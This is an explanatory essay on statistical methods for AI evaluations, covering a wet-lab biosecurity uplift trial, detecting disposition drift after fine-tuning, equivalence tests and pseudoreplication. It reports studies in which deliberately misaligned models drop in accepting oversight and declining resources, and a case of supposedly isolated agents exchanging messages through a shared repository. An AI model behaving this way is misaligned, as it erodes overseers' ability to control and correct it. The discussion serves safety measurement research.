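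The design could detect a smaller percentage-point difference for the core sequence than for cell culture, where the minimum detectable effect is 21 points. But a rise of 21 points from 55% is only a 1.4-fold increase. When the outcome is rare, even a large relative gain produces few extra successes. Detecting a doubling from 6.6% would take about 320 people per group, and detecting a 1.4-fold rise would take about 1,600.

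The trial had this little power because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for core success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, a difference they would have had a 90% chance of detecting with 75 people per group. They had assumed that 58.5% of the internet group would succeed at DNA assembly and 42% at virus production, but only 18% and 12% did. Experts and experienced forecasters surveyed for a companion study predicted core rates of 12% and 27%. At those rates, the power would have been between 70% and 80%.

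After the trial, Hong and colleagues calculated that it had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds and 73% power to detect a tripling. These figures look too high for the test they used, Fisher's test, which has about 24% and 59% power with the same group sizes.

A fivefold uplift is implausible for novices using mid-2025 systems, because the interval for the core sequence ends at 2.62. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

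### Pooling five tasks and 153 people

The core sequence reduces eight weeks of work to one yes or no per person. Hong and colleagues therefore fitted a Bayesian logistic model to success or failure on all five tasks. Their description corresponds to this equation for person i and task t:

logit(p) = αₜ + βₜ × AIᵢ + uᵢ

AIᵢ is 1 for someone in the AI group and 0 otherwise. The three other terms are:

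- αₜ, how easy the task is, drawn from a normal distribution across tasks
- βₜ, the effect of AI on that task, also drawn from a normal distribution across tasks, with mean β and standard deviation σ
- uᵢ, the person's general skill, drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero

Hong and colleagues describe the priors as weakly informative and give the exact values only in their published code. The prior for σ probably matters most, since five tasks provide little information about how much the effect of AI varies between tasks.

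The skill term is necessary because the same people tended to succeed at several tasks. Active Site describes the chance of completing the core sequence as the product of the chances for each task, but this holds only if the tasks are independent. Multiplying the rates in the table predicts two or three completions in the whole trial. The prediction rises to about four if we account for the rule that only people who succeeded at cell culture could attempt virus production, but nine people completed the sequence.

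Pooling the five tasks by hand shows how much the skill term changes the result. Their odds ratios are 1.30, 1.79, 0.82, 1.65 and 1.65. Averaging the logarithms, with more weight on the more precise ones, gives a combined odds ratio of 1.40. If the five results from each person were independent, this estimate would be 1.8 standard errors above no effect, and the probability of a positive effect would be 96% under a flat prior. In planning the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed a correlation of 0.40 between success at cell culture and at virus production. If every pair of tasks has that correlation, five results from one person carry about as much information as two independent ones, and the probability falls to 87%.

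The fitted model gives a ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35 and a 78% probability that AI helps. For a new task drawn from the estimated distribution of tasks, the ratio is 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

Neither estimate should be applied to a task with a very different success rate. Because the model works in log-odds, an effect that raises a success rate from 55% to 66%, a ratio of 1.2, would raise a rate of 6.6% to 10.2%, a ratio of 1.5. The ratio for a workflow also differs from the ratio for a single task. If AI made each of three independent tasks 1.4 times as likely to succeed, completing all three would become 2.7 times as likely.

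### What a probability of 85% means

The interval gives an approximate probability that AI helps on a new task. On the log scale, 0.74 and 2.62 become −0.30 and 0.96. A normal distribution with its central 95% between those limits has a mean of 0.33 and a standard deviation of 0.32. Zero, which means no effect, is 1.03 standard deviations below the mean, so about 85% of the distribution lies above it. Hong and colleagues report 85.5% from the posterior itself.

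After eight weeks of data, there is still about a one-in-seven chance that AI makes no difference or does harm, so this is not proof of uplift. A prior centred on no effect already gives a 50% probability that the effect is positive, and a sceptic with a tighter prior would end up closer to 50%.

The result isn't evidence of no uplift either. Under the same bell curve, the probability that the ratio lies between 0.8 and 1.25, where someone might call the effect negligible, is only about a third. The probability that AI at least doubles success on such a task is 13%. An equivalence test with bounds of 0.8 and 1.25 would fail, and so would a superiority test.

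Hong and colleagues also analysed partial progress by dividing the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps. At 21 of the steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the control group got that far. The steps are far from independent, because the same people attempted every task and nobody reaches a late step without passing the earlier ones, so this result is much more likely to arise by chance than 21 heads in 22 coin tosses. An ordered logistic model of the furthest step each person reached gives probabilities of 81% to 96% that AI helps, depending on the task.

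That model assumes AI raises the odds of passing each step by the same factor. This is doubtful for DNA assembly, where the AI group was ahead at every step except the last and slightly behind on final success. Early progress is a useful outcome when completion is rare, but it doesn't guarantee that more people will finish.

### Choices made before and after the data

Pre-registration means publishing the outcome measure and the test before seeing the results, so that researchers can't pick whichever analysis looks best. Hong and colleagues registered the core sequence and a one-sided test before the trial began, and a full analysis plan before they learned who was in which group. In between, they replaced the planned test with Fisher's exact test because there were so few successes, and they lowered the threshold for success at virus production because they had supplied too little material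 to reach the original one. Neither change is likely to have favoured a group, since the analysts were still blind to the assignments.

The pooled model has less protection against selective analysis because Hong and colleagues added it after low completion rates had weakened the planned tests. They label it post hoc. However, they chose it from four candidates by cross-validation, which scores each candidate on outcomes left out of the fit, and the other three gave similar pooled estimates.

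| Statistical model | AI effects pooled across tasks | Cross-validation score |
|---|---|---|
| With skill term | yes | −309.0 |
| With skill term | no | −310.8 |
| Without skill term | yes | −362.7 |
| Without skill term | no | −364.9 |

Adding the skill term raises the score by about 54 points (higher is better), which strongly supports including it. Pooling the effects of AI raises it by only about two points, so there is little evidence for a shared pattern over five unrelated effects. Pooling is therefore largely an assumption, though a reasonable one when the alternative is estimating each effect from a handful of successes.

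All four candidates also share choices that cross-validation did not test, such as counting the warm-up as one of the tasks. I would treat the 1.42 as a good starting point for planning another trial, not as a second test of the original hypothesis. Researchers could register the same model in advance of the new trial.

### Tasks that depend on one another

Participants chose which tasks to attempt, the tasks became available at different times, and virus production required success at cell culture. Hong and colleagues accept that they can't cleanly separate AI's effect on a single task from these influences.

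In the table of results, AI seems to raise success at virus production by 54%. But among people who had succeeded at cell culture, 14 of 53 in the AI group and 9 of 42 in the internet group went on to produce the virus, a success rate only 23% higher with AI. Much of the apparent gain could come from more people in the AI group getting far enough to try. The 23% figure may itself be biased, because it compares people selected after the random assignment. If AI helped weaker participants through cell culture, the AI group's 53 would be less able on average than the internet group's 42.

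The pooled model accounts for only part of this dependence. Its skill term allows for people who are good at everything, but the model still gives someone who failed at cell culture a chance of producing the virus. A gain in cell culture can therefore count twice, once directly and once through virus production, and the credible interval is probably somewhat too narrow. The comparison of completed core sequences avoids this problem because it depends only on random assignment.

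### Wrong advice from mid-2025 systems

A null result could mean that laboratory skill is hard to learn from text, or that the AI gave bad advice. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that demonstrations matter. But Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, is quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* as saying that the systems would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

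In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the conversations and laboratory notebooks. In the original coding, 56 people in the AI group made the right choice at a planning step of DNA assembly that needs only a computer. Twelve of them eventually succeeded, so nearly four in five seemed to fail at the practical work. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used an approach that could have worked. The 12 successes are 41% of that smaller group, so the practical work looks like much less of an obstacle. These counts cover only the AI group, so they help explain its failures but do not measure uplift. They also suggest that some of the data on intermediate steps are wrong.

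Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 systems no longer make several of the mistakes, and they expect that a trial with newer systems could find more uplift. Hong and colleagues also warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate for frontier AI.

They also argue that people who used AI more did not do better, which would count against a simple relation between use and success. The evidence for this is weak. Each additional standard deviation of use was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success at cell culture, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, so the data are compatible with both no relation and a strong one. The amount of use was also not randomly assigned.

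### Trials with other designs

Active Site plans to repeat its trial, but as of November 2026 there appears to be no published laboratory trial of novices with 2026 systems. Other recent trials have found clearer effects by measuring something easier.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on biology problems they could solve at a computer. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, with an odds ratio of 4.16 (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The paper describes the AI users as 4.16 times more accurate, and a review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), repeats the phrase. The ratio of the two accuracies is closer to 3.4, because an odds ratio exaggerates a ratio of rates. The effect is still large, and even the interval's lower limit is well above 1, the odds ratio for no difference. On one set of long-form virology questions, however,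 the AI users scored slightly lower than the others (0.53 against 0.58).

The starting accuracy of 5% is close to the 6.6% in the laboratory, so a low starting rate alone does not explain why only one trial found an effect. A computer-based test can score many answers per person, while the laboratory trial's primary outcome gave one. The tasks also differ, since an AI can often solve a computer problem itself but cannot handle cells, so we can't assume that the larger effect would also occur in the laboratory.

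METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot outside biology that compares two AI systems with each other, rather than comparing AI with no AI. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make the same machine-learning script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

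This design avoids two problems from the earlier trials. Nobody has to work without AI, a requirement that led developers to withhold tasks from METR's second trial. The continuous outcome also provides information about every participant, not just the few who finish. But the design measures the gain from a newer system over an older one, so it can't show how much either helps compared with the internet alone. Because it uses a single task, it also can't show how the gain varies between tasks, and recruiting more people would make the estimate more precise only for that script.

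## Testing whether a model's dispositions changed after an update

METR's pilot compared a newer system with an older one to see how much more the newer one helped. Safety evaluators make a similar comparison after an update to find out whether the new version behaves worse. An update can change behaviour that nobody meant to change. For example, Betley and colleagues trained a system to write insecure code, and it then gave hostile answers to unrelated questions.

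*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) proposes a way to measure such side effects. A *disposition* is a stable tendency, such as refusing dangerous requests, and *drift* is a change in it. The method adapts an earlier one from *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026), which tested whether cheaper ways of running a system make its answers worse.

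### Positive controls with a known change

Kaplan used two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before answering, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has no separate reasoning phase. Kaplan fine-tuned copies of each on 6,000 medical questions with answers, varying the share of subtly harmful answers from 0% to 100%. The harmful copies are *positive controls*. If a test misses a change that the experimenter deliberately introduced, its failure to find one elsewhere is weak evidence that nothing changed.

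| Question set | Questions | Wordings of each | Answer that counts as aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | 30 | 6 | declines resources or influence that the task does not need |
| Oversight | 30 | 6 | accepts being stopped or modified |
| Harmful requests | 35 | 1 | refuses |

Every copy answered every wording twice, and another language model, Llama-3.3-70B, labelled the answers. Drift is the difference between two copies' rates of aligned answers, paired by wording.

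The reference is usually a copy of the model trained only on correct advice, because even harmless training can change behaviour. For example, Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 19 points after training on correct medical advice. An evaluator who compared the copy trained on harmful advice with the original model would wrongly attribute that drop to the harmful advice as well. But an evaluator who wants the total effect of a real update should use the old version as the reference.

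With reasoning on, the fully harmful Qwen gave aligned answers to 84.5% of the self-interest questions, compared with 96.6% for the reference. The drift was −12.1 points, with a 95% interval from −16.5 to −7.9. A second training run with another random seed gave a drift of −12.4 points.

Kaplan chose self-interest and oversight after a preliminary run on seven dispositions. In that run, self-interest fell by about 18 points while the overall score hardly changed (−2.6, interval −8.2 to 2.4). A disposition chosen for its large effect will usually show a smaller one when tested again, so Kaplan wrote new questions for the main experiments.

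A positive control shows that the test can detect a change, but not that it measures the size of the change correctly. In the earlier paper, Kaplan predicted that two deliberately degraded versions of a system would lose 0.59 and 1.05 points on a seven-point quality scale. They lost 1.07 and 1.67. The predicted order was right, but the size of the losses depended on the test problems and on how the system chose its words.

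### A null test on an unchanged system

Every copy answered each wording twice, so Kaplan could compare each copy's first set of answers with its second. The true difference between the two sets is zero, so any significant result is a false alarm. Across 40 such comparisons for each question set, the 95% interval excluded zero twice for self-interest, once for oversight and never for harmful requests.

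Two false alarms in 40 comparisons are consistent with the intended false-alarm rate of 5%, but also with any true rate from 0.6% to 17%. If all 120 comparisons are independent, their three false alarms narrow that range to 0.5%–7%.

The null test also covers only the noise between two samples taken under the same conditions. When Kaplan ran the original Qwen on a later server, its self-interest score was 2.8 points lower than on the first, with an interval from −5.6 to −0.3. The difference was significant even though the model had not changed. Comparing stored results from the old version with new results from the updated one risks the same false alarm. Evaluators can avoid this by running both versions side by side.

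### Resampling questions instead of paraphrases

Two copies of a system each answer 30 questions about self-interest, with six wordings per question and two attempts per wording, which gives 360 pairs of answers. If training has changed how the system responds to one question, all 12 pairs for that question tend to shift in the same direction.

Kaplan uses a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole questions and keeps all 12 pairs for each. The variance was up to 3.0 times what it would be if the pairs were independent. At 3.0 times, 360 pairs provide only as much information as 120 independent pairs.

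Correlation between answers to the same prompt can matter more for a single system's score. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), four systems gave a total of 20 answers to each of 120 prompts, and this correlation was 0.258. It increases the variance of the average by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.258, or 5.9, so the 2,400 answers give about as much precision as 407 independent ones.

Kaplan finds that most of the noise comes from the systems' own randomness and little from the scorer, and recommends adding questions rather than improving the scorer. The recommendation is sound, but the percentages are shares of the variance of a single pair of answers, not of the average. For the fully harmful Qwen with reasoning off, randomness and scorer noise make up 75% of the variance of one pair. Averaging 360 pairs reduces this part much more than it reduces the variance from differences between the 30 questions.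 Since the correlation triples the variance of the average, randomness and scorer noise account for only a quarter of it (0.75/3.0), so asking the same questions more often would barely help.

The minimum detectable effects, in percentage points, are:

| Comparison | Self-interest | Oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on: 75% harmful against correct advice | 3.2 | 5.7 | 14.7 |
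| Qwen, reasoning off: correct advice against original | 6.5 | 8.6 | 23.3 |
| Llama: correct advice against original | 10.8 | 11.3 | 19.6 |

Detecting a two-point drift in self-interest would take about 77 questions in the first row and 875 in the last, each with six wordings and two attempts.

### A precise setting that hid the change

The test is most precise for Qwen with reasoning on, because about 95% of its answers are aligned and they vary little. But reasoning also hid most of the drift:

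| Harmful share of training answers (%) | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.0 | −4.7 | – |
| 50 | −0.9 | −15.0 | – |
| 75 | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90 | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100 | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

Readings of Qwen's internal activations also changed steadily with the harmful share. In another experiment, allowing the 75% copy 256 tokens of reasoning reduced its drift from 21 points to 5. Kaplan suggests that the training, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning, or that reasoning lets its original safety training take effect. The experiments don't show which explanation is correct.

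An evaluator who chose the setting with the smallest standard error would have missed the change. The reasoning setting is part of the estimand, and Kaplan recommends testing with reasoning both on and off.

### Whether the scorer's errors cancel

When the scorer labelled 600 answers a second time, 98.5% of the labels stayed the same, which shows consistency but doesn't establish accuracy. To check accuracy, Kaplan labelled 20 answers, and an AI assistant labelled those and 40 more. The scorer agreed with these labels 96% of the time when an answer took a clear position. In a separate check on harmful requests, it agreed in 71 of 72 cases, though the true disagreement rate could be as high as 7.5%.

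Kaplan cites the null test as direct evidence that the scorer's errors cancel when it rates both versions. But the null test compares a version with itself, so the errors would cancel even if the scorer treated a different version quite differently. An update that makes answers vaguer, for example, could change the scorer's error rates. Separate corrections for each system address this problem.

Some of Kaplan's results depend on the scorer, which has to choose a label even when an answer misunderstands the question. With reasoning off, Qwen seemed to become 5.0 points *more* aligned after training on correct advice, and the interval excluded zero. Leaving out the answers that took no position cut the gain to 2.5 points, which was no longer significant. The large drifts remained, with the 30.4-point drop shrinking to 27.5 points.

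### Two one-sided tests

After training on correct advice, Llama's self-interest score was 2.2 points lower than the original model's, with a 90% interval from −8.6 to 4.2. This implies a standard error of 3.9 points, so the estimate is 0.57 standard errors from zero and p = 0.57. An evaluator needs an equivalence test to conclude that nothing important changed.

Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains the usual version, called *two one-sided tests*. With bounds of five points either way, one test asks whether the data rule out a drop of five points or more, and the other asks the same about a rise:

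- Drop: (−2.2 + 5)/3.9 = 0.72, p = 0.24
- Rise: (−2.2 − 5)/3.9 = −1.85, p = 0.03

Both p-values must be below 0.05 to conclude equivalence. The data rule out a rise of five points but not a drop of the same size, so the result is neither significantly different from zero nor equivalent to it. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains that checking whether the 90% interval lies inside the bounds always gives the same conclusion. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two one-sided tests has a 5% error rate.

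Kaplan's two papers contain examples of all four possible outcomes:

| Comparison | Difference | Bounds | Different from zero | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on: 100% harmful against correct advice | −12.1 | ±5 | yes | no |
| Qwen, reasoning on: 75% harmful against correct advice | −1.2 | ±5 | no | yes |
| Llama: faster method of generating text against the ordinary one | −0.14 | ±0.3 | yes | yes |
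| Llama: correct advice against original | −2.2 | ±5 | no | no |

The third row comes from the earlier paper and uses the seven-point quality scale. In theory, the faster method leaves the distribution of answers unchanged, so the comparison was a second null test, this time of the software. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.27 to −0.01, and Kaplan could not explain the deficit. Even if the deficit is real, it is too small to matter by the standard set in advance.

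The second row's result is less certain than its 90% interval of −2.9 to 0.9 suggests, because the two copies ran on different servers, which can shift a score by about three points. A shift of that size could move the lower limit past −5. In a later experiment that cut reasoning off at 4,096 tokens, the 75% copy showed a significant drop of 4.4 points.

Bounds need to be fixed in advance because any result is equivalent to zero if the bounds are wide enough. Kaplan fixed the ±0.3 bounds in the earlier paper in advance. Planning for the drift paper used five points as "no effect", but Kaplan says this figure was not fixed before the measurements. The paper therefore also reports the narrowest bounds that each result would pass, such as ±8.6 for Llama, so that readers can compare them with their own standard.

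When researchers have no theoretical or practical basis for a bound, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the study can reliably detect. This is risky in safety testing. For Llama that effect is 10.8 points, and the inconclusive result would pass as equivalent because the test had few questions. The bound should be the smallest increase in harm that would change the decision to release the model.

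If Llama's true drift is zero, an evaluator would need about 155 questions for an 80% chance of establishing equivalence within five points. An evaluator who only needs to rule out a decline can run the first test alone, which would take about 110 questions.

### No harmful act in 300 attempts

Some harmful acts are so rare that they may never occur during a test. If an act has probability p on each attempt, the chance of seeing none in 300 independent attempts is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This equals 5% when p is 1.0%, so 300 attempts without the act are still consistent with a rate of about 1%. In general, the upper limit after n such attempts is roughly 3/n, a shortcut that *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes for side effects not seen in a drug trial. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that ruling out a rate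 of 0.1% takes 2,995 attempts without the act.

Even if neither version shows the unwanted behavior in 300 attempts each, the update could have raised its true rate from 0.1% to 0.9%.

Comparing two low rates takes more data than bounding one. For unpaired attempts, Miller's planning formula gives the number needed per version:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

Distinguishing a 1% rate of harmful acts from a 2% rate takes about 2,300 attempts per version, which would produce about 23 harmful acts from one version and 46 from the other. Detecting a rise from 0.4% to 0.9%, an example Kaplan gives, takes about 4,000 attempts per version.

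If attempts at the same item are correlated, extra attempts may not make up for having too few items. If the differences between the versions have a correlation of 0.1 within an item, 23 attempts at each of 100 items count as about 720 independent attempts, not 2,300. Even unlimited attempts at those items would count as only 1,000 (100/0.1), so an evaluator who needs the equivalent of 2,300 independent attempts needs more than 230 items, however many attempts are made at each.

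A test is more efficient if safe and unsafe systems perform very differently on it. Kaur imagines an attack that succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If it fails once, the odds that the system is safe rise ninefold. It would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts to get the same evidence if the unsafe system misbehaves on 0.1% of them and the safe one on 0.05%. An evaluator would have to measure the attack's real success rates on systems already known to be safe or unsafe. Deliberately altered copies like Kaplan's could serve as the unsafe ones. The test would still not measure how often the system causes harm in ordinary use.

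### Certifying a low failure rate with an imperfect judge

Evaluators sometimes need to know whether the new version's failure rate is below a fixed tolerance, whether or not it has changed. For example, a rise from 1% to 4% stays within a tolerance of 5%. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) develops a test for this purpose that uses many verdicts from an LLM judge and a small random sample of human labels.

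The evaluator estimates the judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate from the human labels, then uses the equation behind the Rogan–Gladen correction to calculate the share of answers the judge would flag if the true failure rate equaled the tolerance. With a tolerance of 5%, a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, this share is 0.90 × 5% + 0.05 × 95%, or 9.25%. To get a cutoff, the evaluator subtracts 1.645 standard errors, which include the uncertainty in the judge's estimated error rates. The system is certified only if the judge flags a share below the cutoff. With 10,000 judged answers and 600 human labels, the cutoff is about 7.7%.

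Suppose the true failure rate is 3%, so the system deserves to pass. The formulas give these approximate chances that it does:

| Test | Chance of certification (%) |
|---|---|
| 600 human labels alone | 78 |
| With the judge, false-alarm rate 5% | 54 |
| With the judge, false-alarm rate 1% | 93 |
| With the judge, false-alarm rate known to be exactly 5% and sensitivity exactly 90% | nearly 100 |

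In the second row, uncertainty about the judge's false alarms makes the test worse, as it did for the Rogan–Gladen correction. Feng and colleagues derive a condition for when a judge helps, and the same judge would help with a tolerance of 25% and a true rate of 20%. Feng and colleagues call the difference between using estimated and exactly known error rates the "oracle gap", and found it in experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe chatbot answers. Prediction-powered methods, the family that includes PPI++, usually had more power than their test but did not eliminate the gap.

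Feng and colleagues' theorem limits the probability of false certification to 5% plus an error term, although they call this a finite-sample guarantee. The error term shrinks as the numbers of judged answers and of harmful and harmless human labels grow. In the example, only about 18 of the 600 labelled answers are harmful. They acknowledge that the approximation may fail for rare events and suggest exact intervals instead. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, a random sample of 600 would more likely than not contain no harmful answers, in which case the evaluator could not estimate the judge's sensitivity.

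## How the assumptions differ from experiments on people

Kaplan's drift tests compare two versions of a system much as a psychologist compares two groups of participants. They use the same equations, and so the same assumptions from human research: participants are drawn separately from a population, do not affect one another, and remain the same people throughout the study. Some of these assumptions hold better for AI systems than for people, but others fail in ways that more data cannot fix.

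### A new session is not a new participant

Running 1,000 sessions with one AI system samples the same network each time, so it doesn't measure differences between individuals as testing 1,000 people does. Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, accepts that answers from fresh sessions may be independent draws from that system's distribution of outputs, but warns that counting them as participants inflates the sample size. One of Lin's examples is the "wisdom of crowds", in which the average of many people's guesses is often accurate because their errors partly cancel. Simulated crowds did not reproduce this effect because their members' errors were not independent.

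If each session starts with an empty memory and contains one item, repeated sessions with one system belong to the attempt term in the first section's general equation. They measure how consistently that system answers, not how other systems would answer. If a session contains 40 items, earlier answers can influence later ones, so the statistical model needs a random effect for session, just as it needs a random effect for person when each person reads 40 sentences.

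*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) distinguishes the unit of observation, one answer, from the experimental unit, the smallest thing the researcher samples or manipulates independently. The experimental unit is the system in a comparison of many systems, and the prompt in a study of prompt wording. Treating single answers as experimental units is called *pseudoreplication*.

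Hua, Cheng and Zhu (2024), in *The Career Interests of Large Language Models*, gave four systems a careers questionnaire "as if they were human participants". Each system rated 60 work tasks 20 times, which makes 4,800 ratings. The published tests have 216 degrees of freedom, which is the 240 combinations of system and task minus 24 estimated averages, one for each system in each of six kinds of work. The 20 repeats therefore did not inflate the sample size. But all four systems rated the same 60 tasks, so the tests still count each task four times. A claim that these systems prefer social work to clerical work has to generalise to other tasks, so the test should be based on the 60 tasks, which in six categories leave only 54 degrees of freedom. The result would probably still be significant, because the F statistic for differences between categories was 32, and even a quarter of that would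 be enough.

### A thousand calls on twenty prompts

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a system agrees with false medical claims more often when the user says "I am a doctor". The evaluator writes 20 prompts, each with and without that sentence, and runs each version 25 times, which makes 1,000 calls in all. The system agrees with the false claims in 56% of the calls that include the sentence and 44% of the calls that don't.

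The variance of a single yes-or-no answer is about 0.25. Suppose it has these components:

- 0.105 from prompts, because some claims are more believable than others
- 0.045 from prompt×framing, because the sentence matters more for some claims
- 0.100 from attempt noise

The table shows what three analyses would make of the 12-point gap.

| Analysis | Standard error (points) | Gap in standard errors | p |
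|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 independent answers | 3.1 | 3.8 | 0.0001 |
| Random intercept for each prompt | 2.2 | 5.4 | below 0.0000001 |
| Random intercept and slope for each prompt | 7.0 | 1.7 | 0.10 |

The last row uses the square root of 2 × (0.045/20 + 0.100/500), which is the formula from the first section without raters. This analysis is equivalent to a paired t-test on 20 differences, one per prompt. If the sentence had no effect on average, the first analysis would still give a false positive in about 38% of studies.

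Adding only a random intercept makes the error worse. The intercept removes differences in the claims' believability from the noise, but the analysis still assumes that the sentence has the same effect on every claim. Lin's minimal code for such data has random intercepts for session and item only, with a note that random slopes may be warranted. Here the random slope is essential, even if the software gives a convergence warning.

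The 12-point gap may well be real for these 20 prompts, since its standard error is 2.0 points when the prompts are treated as fixed. But the data cannot support a claim about medical prompts in general, for the reason Clark gave about words.

The minimum detectable effect of this design is about 20 points, and unlimited calls on the same prompts would lower it only to about 19. If the evaluator instead used the same 1,000 calls to run each version once on 500 prompts, the standard error would be 2.4 points and the minimum detectable effect 6.7. The prompts should also differ in format. Lin's 2025 review cites accuracy changes of up to 76 percentage points from trivial edits such as extra spaces or punctuation, and 20 prompts with one shared format sample that source of variation only once.

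### Whether a few systems are a random sample

Human participants are rarely a random sample, but they come from a large population of separate individuals. AI systems come from a few companies, which often release several related systems, and researchers choose among them for convenience. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026), a study of simulated social media, piloted seven systems and dropped three because their output was too long or hard to process. The remaining four were therefore selected for following formatting instructions, and such systems may also respond to the experiment differently from those that were dropped.

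This matters for claims about language models in general, but not for a comparison of A with B, where both systems are fixed effects. Suppose an effect varies between systems with a standard deviation of five points. With four systems, the average effect must exceed 8.0 points to be significant, even if each system's effect is known exactly. With 20 systems, it must exceed 2.3 points. Lin suggests about 20 systems for stable variance estimates and treats results from fewer than five as descriptive, though no single cutoff suits every design.

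Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026), in *DEPART*, had seven. They fitted a Bayesian hierarchical model to scores on 15 benchmarks in 63 languages and treated the systems as draws from a normal distribution. Two of the components show very different patterns for knowledge questions and reasoning:

| Component | Knowledge: share (%) | Knowledge: SD (points) | Reasoning: share (%) | Reasoning: SD (points) |
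|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | 66.7 | 14.9 | 12.7 | 5.7 |
| System×benchmark | 13.6 | 6.1 | 46.3 | 11.9 |

With seven independent draws, the 95% interval for a standard deviation runs from 0.64 to 2.2 times the estimate, even if each draw is known exactly. For knowledge questions, the interval is 9.6 to 33 points, so the systems' share of the variance could be from 45% to 91% with the other components held constant. For reasoning, the interval for the system component extends to 12.6 points, slightly above the estimate for system×benchmark. The interaction is therefore larger than the system component for these seven systems, but this is less certain for others.

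The seven systems are not independent draws either. Two are from Qwen, two from Cohere and two from Sarvam, and the seventh is GPT-OSS. They range from about 3.5 billion to 122 billion parameters, and in each same-developer pair the larger system scored 14 to 24 points higher on knowledge questions. Much of the 66.7% therefore comes from including both small and large systems, and seven systems of similar size would probably have given a smaller share.

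Agreement between systems is also weaker evidence when the systems are related. Uppadhyay and colleagues found that their seven systems rank languages in a similar order of difficulty. If systems from the same provider fully duplicated each other's rankings, the seven would count as about four. Uppadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that, with only seven systems, the prior shrinks the random slopes heavily. Their findings about languages are better supported because they draw on more than 60 languages.

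An analyst with only a few systems should usually treat them as fixed and name them in the conclusion. Partial pooling can still improve the estimate for each system, but it does not make a convenience sample random. Messing and Anand faced the same problem with LLM judges.

### Links between runs

People get tired, learn from earlier questions and talk to other participants. An AI system does none of this if the evaluator clears its memory after every attempt, so independence between attempts is often a better assumption for systems than for people. The assumption fails when attempts share something outside the system's memory.

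A *response cache*, for example, stores an answer and returns it when the same request arrives again. Lin notes that OpenAI and Anthropic did not do this when the workflow was written, but that researchers' own software may. Twenty-five cached answers are one attempt copied 25 times, and an analyst who didn't know this would estimate the attempt noise as zero. Word-for-word repeats of long answers at a normal temperature are a warning sign. Evaluators can switch the cache off or add a unique identifier to each request. (Caching the *prompt* is harmless, because the system still generates a new answer.)

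Agents can also make their runs dependent by communicating with each other. In a July 2026 evaluation at OpenAI, about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared software repository, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Some achieved things together that they could not have achieved alone. If the outcomes of 1,200 runs have a correlation of only 0.01, they provide as much information about the average as 92 independent runs.

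Runs that share tools or files can affect one another, which makes their results correlated across items. A random effect for item cannot represent this correlation. If two systems share an environment, one may even benefit from the other's work, which biases the estimated difference between them. Each run needs its own copy of every tool and file store. Where that is impossible, the analyst should treat each group of connected runs as a single unit, as medical researchers do when they randomise whole hospitals.

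### Variation at temperature zero

Like a person, a system often gives different answers to the same question, even at temperature zero, where many evaluators expect identical ones. This happens because computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that a graphics processor gives identical results when it repeats the same multiplication on the same data. But providers process requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. Batch size varies with server load, and this is the main cause of varying answers, according to a passage from the lab's post quoted by Willison (2025). In the lab's test, 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different outputs, according to msuiche, in *The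 hidden math bug that makes AI unpredictable*.

*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) measured how batching affects the output of small open models. Rerunning the same text alone changed nothing. Running it in a batch of 32 changed the most probable token at 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19%), and only where the top two candidates were nearly tied. At that rate, if the changes were independent, 61% of 500-token answers would contain at least one. On school math problems, 54% of generated answers differed somewhere when the problems were run in a batch instead of alone.

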